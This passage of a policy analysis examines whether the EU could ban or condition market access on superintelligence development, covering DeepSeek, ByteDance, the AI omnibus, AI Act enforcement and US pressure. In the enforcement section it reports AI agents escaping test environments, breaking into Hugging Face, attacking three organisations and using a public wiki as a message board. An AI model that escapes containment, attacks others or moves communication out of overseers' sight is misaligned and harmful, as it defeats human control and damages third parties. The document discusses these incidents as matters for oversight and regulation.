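Employees are debating whether to keep a model for internal use instead of selling it, and neither company has adopted this as a policy. If one did, a product ban would have almost no effect on it, because it could still use the model to do research and to write the software it sells in Europe. A conduct condition, which would make access to the EU market depend on the lab's conduct, would put those software sales at risk if officials could find out what the lab was doing.

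### Chinese labs

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known in Europe, has shown little fear of losing access to the European market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked what the company did with Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and DeepSeek continued to operate elsewhere.

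Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending German users' data to China. She asked it to comply or withdraw its app, and it did neither. In June 2025 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which left the two American companies to decide whether to remove it. European regulators thus have some power over a lab that ignores them, through the companies that distribute its app.

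Italy's competition authority had more success with a smaller demand. It investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can generate false information, and it closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings. It seems DeepSeek will also follow a European rule that requires very little of it.

No Chinese lab was on the Commission's list of GPAI Code signatories in September 2026. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, did sign the section of the Transparency Code for organisations that use AI to publish content. Lenovo sells a lot of computers in Europe, so it has more reason than DeepSeek to stay on good terms with the Commission.

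How much business a company could lose in Europe matters more than its nationality. DeepSeek does not publish its revenue by country, but it gives its models away and has no other large business in Europe. MiniMax, a Chinese lab that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported that about 70% of its revenue came from outside mainland China, although only part of that was European. ByteDance, which also develops advanced AI models, owns TikTok, which has about 200 million users in Europe. If the EU made market access depend on the conduct of the whole corporate group, TikTok's European business would be at risk, so the rule might worry ByteDance more than it would worry some American labs.

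ByteDance has given way to the EU before. In 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that paid people in France and Spain to watch videos, because the rewards might be addictive. ByteDance suspended the rewards within days and later promised never to bring them back in the EU. Even in this case the company treated Europe separately, since the promise did not cover other countries.

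Freely downloadable models are also a problem for a market ban. Labs such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models without the lab's help. Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its cloud service the day before the Italian order, which applied to DeepSeek's handling of data but not to the model itself.

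The EU could forbid European companies to host or use a banned model whose weights DeepSeek had published. That might work fairly well against the largest models, which need a data centre to run, but nobody could recall copies already downloaded. The ban would also put little pressure on a lab that gives the model away. DeepSeek might stop publishing its weights if it built something as valuable as superintelligence. A product ban would then be easier to enforce in Europe, but DeepSeek could still sell the system in China.

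## How governments have behaved

The EU's treatment of its existing AI rules gives labs some indication of whether it would pass a ban on superintelligence, enforce it and keep it over US objections. During 2026, the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act, added a prohibition to it and began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety failures.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The European Parliament gave its final approval to the AI omnibus on 16 June 2026, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The law mainly delays the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), some now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028.

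In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also late. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped steer the omnibus through Parliament, argues more broadly that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the world's rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

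Critics reply that the delay leaves people unprotected from systems already in use and rewards the companies that lobbied for it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook" (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*).

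The delay gives labs some reason to expect that the EU would soften a ban before it took effect. But the omnibus kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to a superintelligence ban. The postponed rules also cover thousands of ordinary European businesses, whereas very few European companies are trying to build superintelligence. A product ban would not harm most European businesses until someone had a superintelligent system to sell, though a conduct condition could make them lose access to the American models they use now.

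"Nudifier" apps turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. Legislators added a ban on them to the Commission's original proposal after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and children around the start of 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Legislators could move this quickly partly because the apps had identifiable victims and almost no commercial defenders, whereas superintelligence has no victims yet and a ban on it would have rich opponents.

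### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models, including demanding information, ordering recalls and imposing fines. By early December, it had publicly used only its power to demand information.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 companies, mostly ones that were not already talking to the office informally. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme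 cases. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility in connection with particular incidents.

The most serious incidents happened during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report (summarised in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). The Commission also wanted to know how often such incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

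On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

These cases could settle whether the Act covers a lab's unreleased models, which matters a great deal for a ban. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and legal experts doubt that it covers what happened inside the two labs. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting round this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission fined a lab on that basis and the EU's courts upheld the fine, Europe would have a precedent for punishing a foreign company over how it develops AI. That would still fall far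 short of a conduct condition, because the Commission would be penalising poor precautions and the company could carry on with its research. If the courts rejected that interpretation, legislators would have to rewrite the exclusion before they could regulate a lab's unreleased models.

Officials would also need to find out what labs are doing. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warn that the strictest duties rest on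 what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company has used, and a conduct condition would depend on that ability.

The EU has some access to US labs' models. By 10 September its cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. OpenAI also filed an incident report, as the Act requires, after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. A lab secretly developing superintelligence would have much less reason to volunteer information than OpenAI, whose agents had already left traces on other people's computers.

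### Pacing the frontier

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used her State of the Union speech to call for slower development of the most advanced AI. She said the heads of the leading companies wanted to slow down on "self-recursive" models, which help to improve themselves. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she told Parliament.

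Ursula von der Leyen took the phrase "pace the frontier" from an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published four days earlier. Amodei urged labs to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He also wanted the US government to exempt labs from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

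Von der Leyen promised to invite frontier AI labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She didn't set a date, name the companies or propose a ban. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, said the EU still had no clear red lines and no answer to what it would do about a system that might not remain under human control.

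Some members of Parliament objected that most of the leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Von der Leyen said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to benefit most from it. Europe has few labs to protect, which makes a ban easier to pass but also means that restricting its own companies can't slow the frontier much. The Green member Alexandra Geese complained that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Amodei's essay.

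The EU's national leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November, where Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton briefed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). The agenda covered both AI's risks and the growth of Europe's own industry, whose planned "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) had stalled. Leaders who want those centres to attract AI developers may be reluctant to threaten the same companies with exclusion.

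### A treaty or a European ban

When Parliament debated global AI rules on 22 October, several members compared AI with nuclear weapons. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind the United States and China. He would build it on the Hiroshima AI Process, under which the G7 countries agreed voluntary principles for advanced AI in 2023. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with compulsory testing before AI systems go on sale.

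Lagodinsky's treaty would require the American and Chinese governments to restrain labs on their own territory, which a European product ban cannot do. Voss's inspectors could supply the evidence needed for a conduct condition if those governments let them in. Kokalari objected to Greens' and Socialists' demands for more regulation, saying that they lived on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind.

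On 12 November Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) shows that this call is a small part of the text, which mostly concerns the use of AI in elections and public institutions. The vote is therefore weak evidence of support for restraining superintelligence.

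The Commission is also pursuing an international agreement. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU has renewed its push for a global pact since November's midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, is raising it at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Von der Leyen said working with Congress would take time.

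The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires its members to consider whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In 2026 the European Parliament consented to the EU joining the convention, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The requirement leaves the decision to each government and concerns how people use AI, so it would not oblige anyone to stop building superintelligence.

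All these proposals point towards a treaty that includes the United States and China. None would have the EU ban superintelligence alone. European leaders could still use the threat of a ban to get other countries to negotiate, but they have not said they intend to.

### American pressure

The US government has fought European digital rules since early 2025, mostly ones other than the AI Act. Its main targets have been the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. The table lists some of the clearest clashes.

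| American action | European rules at issue | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: a White House memorandum threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations | Mainly platform laws and national digital taxes | Fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April under the Digital Markets Act |
| April 2025: the US mission to the EU objected to the draft GPAI Code | AI Act | Published the code in July |
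| September 2025: President Trump threatened a trade investigation after the EU fined Google €2.95 billion | Competition law | Kept the fine |
| November 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered relief on steel tariffs in return for softer digital rules | Mainly platform laws | Refused to negotiate over its laws |
| December 2025: the US threatened European service companies, including SAP and Mistral, and barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four others from entering the country | Mainly platform laws | Condemned the entry bans and kept a €120 million fine on X |

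The EU made concessions in a joint statement on trade in August 2025. It promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and confirmed that it would not charge internet companies fees for using telecoms networks, but it did not agree to change its platform laws. The AI omnibus looks like a larger concession, but it is difficult to tell how much American pressure contributed to it, because Airbus and Mistral, as well as American officials, had wanted lighter AI rules.

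The United States has also opposed AI regulation itself. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The title of Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) suggests that the Trump administration has since chosen a voluntary approach at home. Soares and Jahangir report that, after Amodei's essay, American officials argued that slowing down could give China an advantage. A government that holds this view would probably resist a conduct condition harder than it has resisted fines on Google, because the EU would be asking American labs to give up the race altogether.

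A product ban might provoke much less resistance from the United States, since its labs could keep building for other markets. For the same reason, it is the form of ban least likely to affect those labs.

The US government can also cut Europe off. In June 2026 it barred non-Americans from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic had to suspend access for all customers (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). The order was not a response to European regulation, and it did not last, since the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 by September. But it showed how exposed European users are and gave European governments good reason to fear losing access again. That fear could make them reluctant to enforce a conduct condition, which relies on labs fearing the loss of the European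 market.

The European Parliament has asked for some protection against this kind of pressure. It wants trade agreements to preserve Europe's freedom to regulate and the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*. That access would help officials investigate foreign labs, if the United States ever agreed to it.

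### Who has copied the AI Act

The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* records that, in the same trade resolution, Parliament called for the EU to promote the AI Act as an international benchmark. Few governments have treated it as one. By contrast, well over 100 countries have data protection laws, many of which borrow from the GDPR or its predecessor. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI Act is only two years old, but several governments that seemed likely to follow it have already held back.

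Among the large economies, South Korea came closest to copying the EU's AI Act. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" systems much as the EU's law does on high-risk ones, and it applies to some foreign companies. But its maximum fine is only about $20,000, and it has no list of prohibited practices. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk. Kazakhstan went further in copying the EU's prohibitions, banning social scoring and some manipulative systems in November 2025.

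Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines. Canada's AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill with European-style risk levels and prohibitions, but the lower house did not vote on it during 2025.

Among American states, Colorado followed the European approach most closely. Its 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination, but legislators postponed its start date. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas removed most such duties from its own bill before passing it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

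California and New York passed laws in 2025 that resemble the safety chapter of the GPAI Code. Both require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The states may not have copied Europe, because California's legislators had been working on such rules since early 2024, before the code existed. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies that had signed the European code as complying with the state's requirements. It seems to have wanted to avoid following two sets of rules, rather than to impose the European rules on domestic rivals, as Bradford's theory would predict.

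Siegmann and Anderljung considered China a plausible imitator of EU rules. China drew on the GDPR for its 2021 privacy law, but its main AI rules draw much less on EU law. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic images and voices in January 2023 and public chatbots that August, all before the EU adopted the AI Act. These rules require companies to register algorithms with the state and keep generated content within political limits, which are not European aims. China's labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. The Chinese government planned a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, and scholars who drafted versions of it studied the AI Act, but China had not passed one by the end of 2025.

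China's chatbot rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The AI Act has a similar exemption, so a product ban added to either would leave the same gap.
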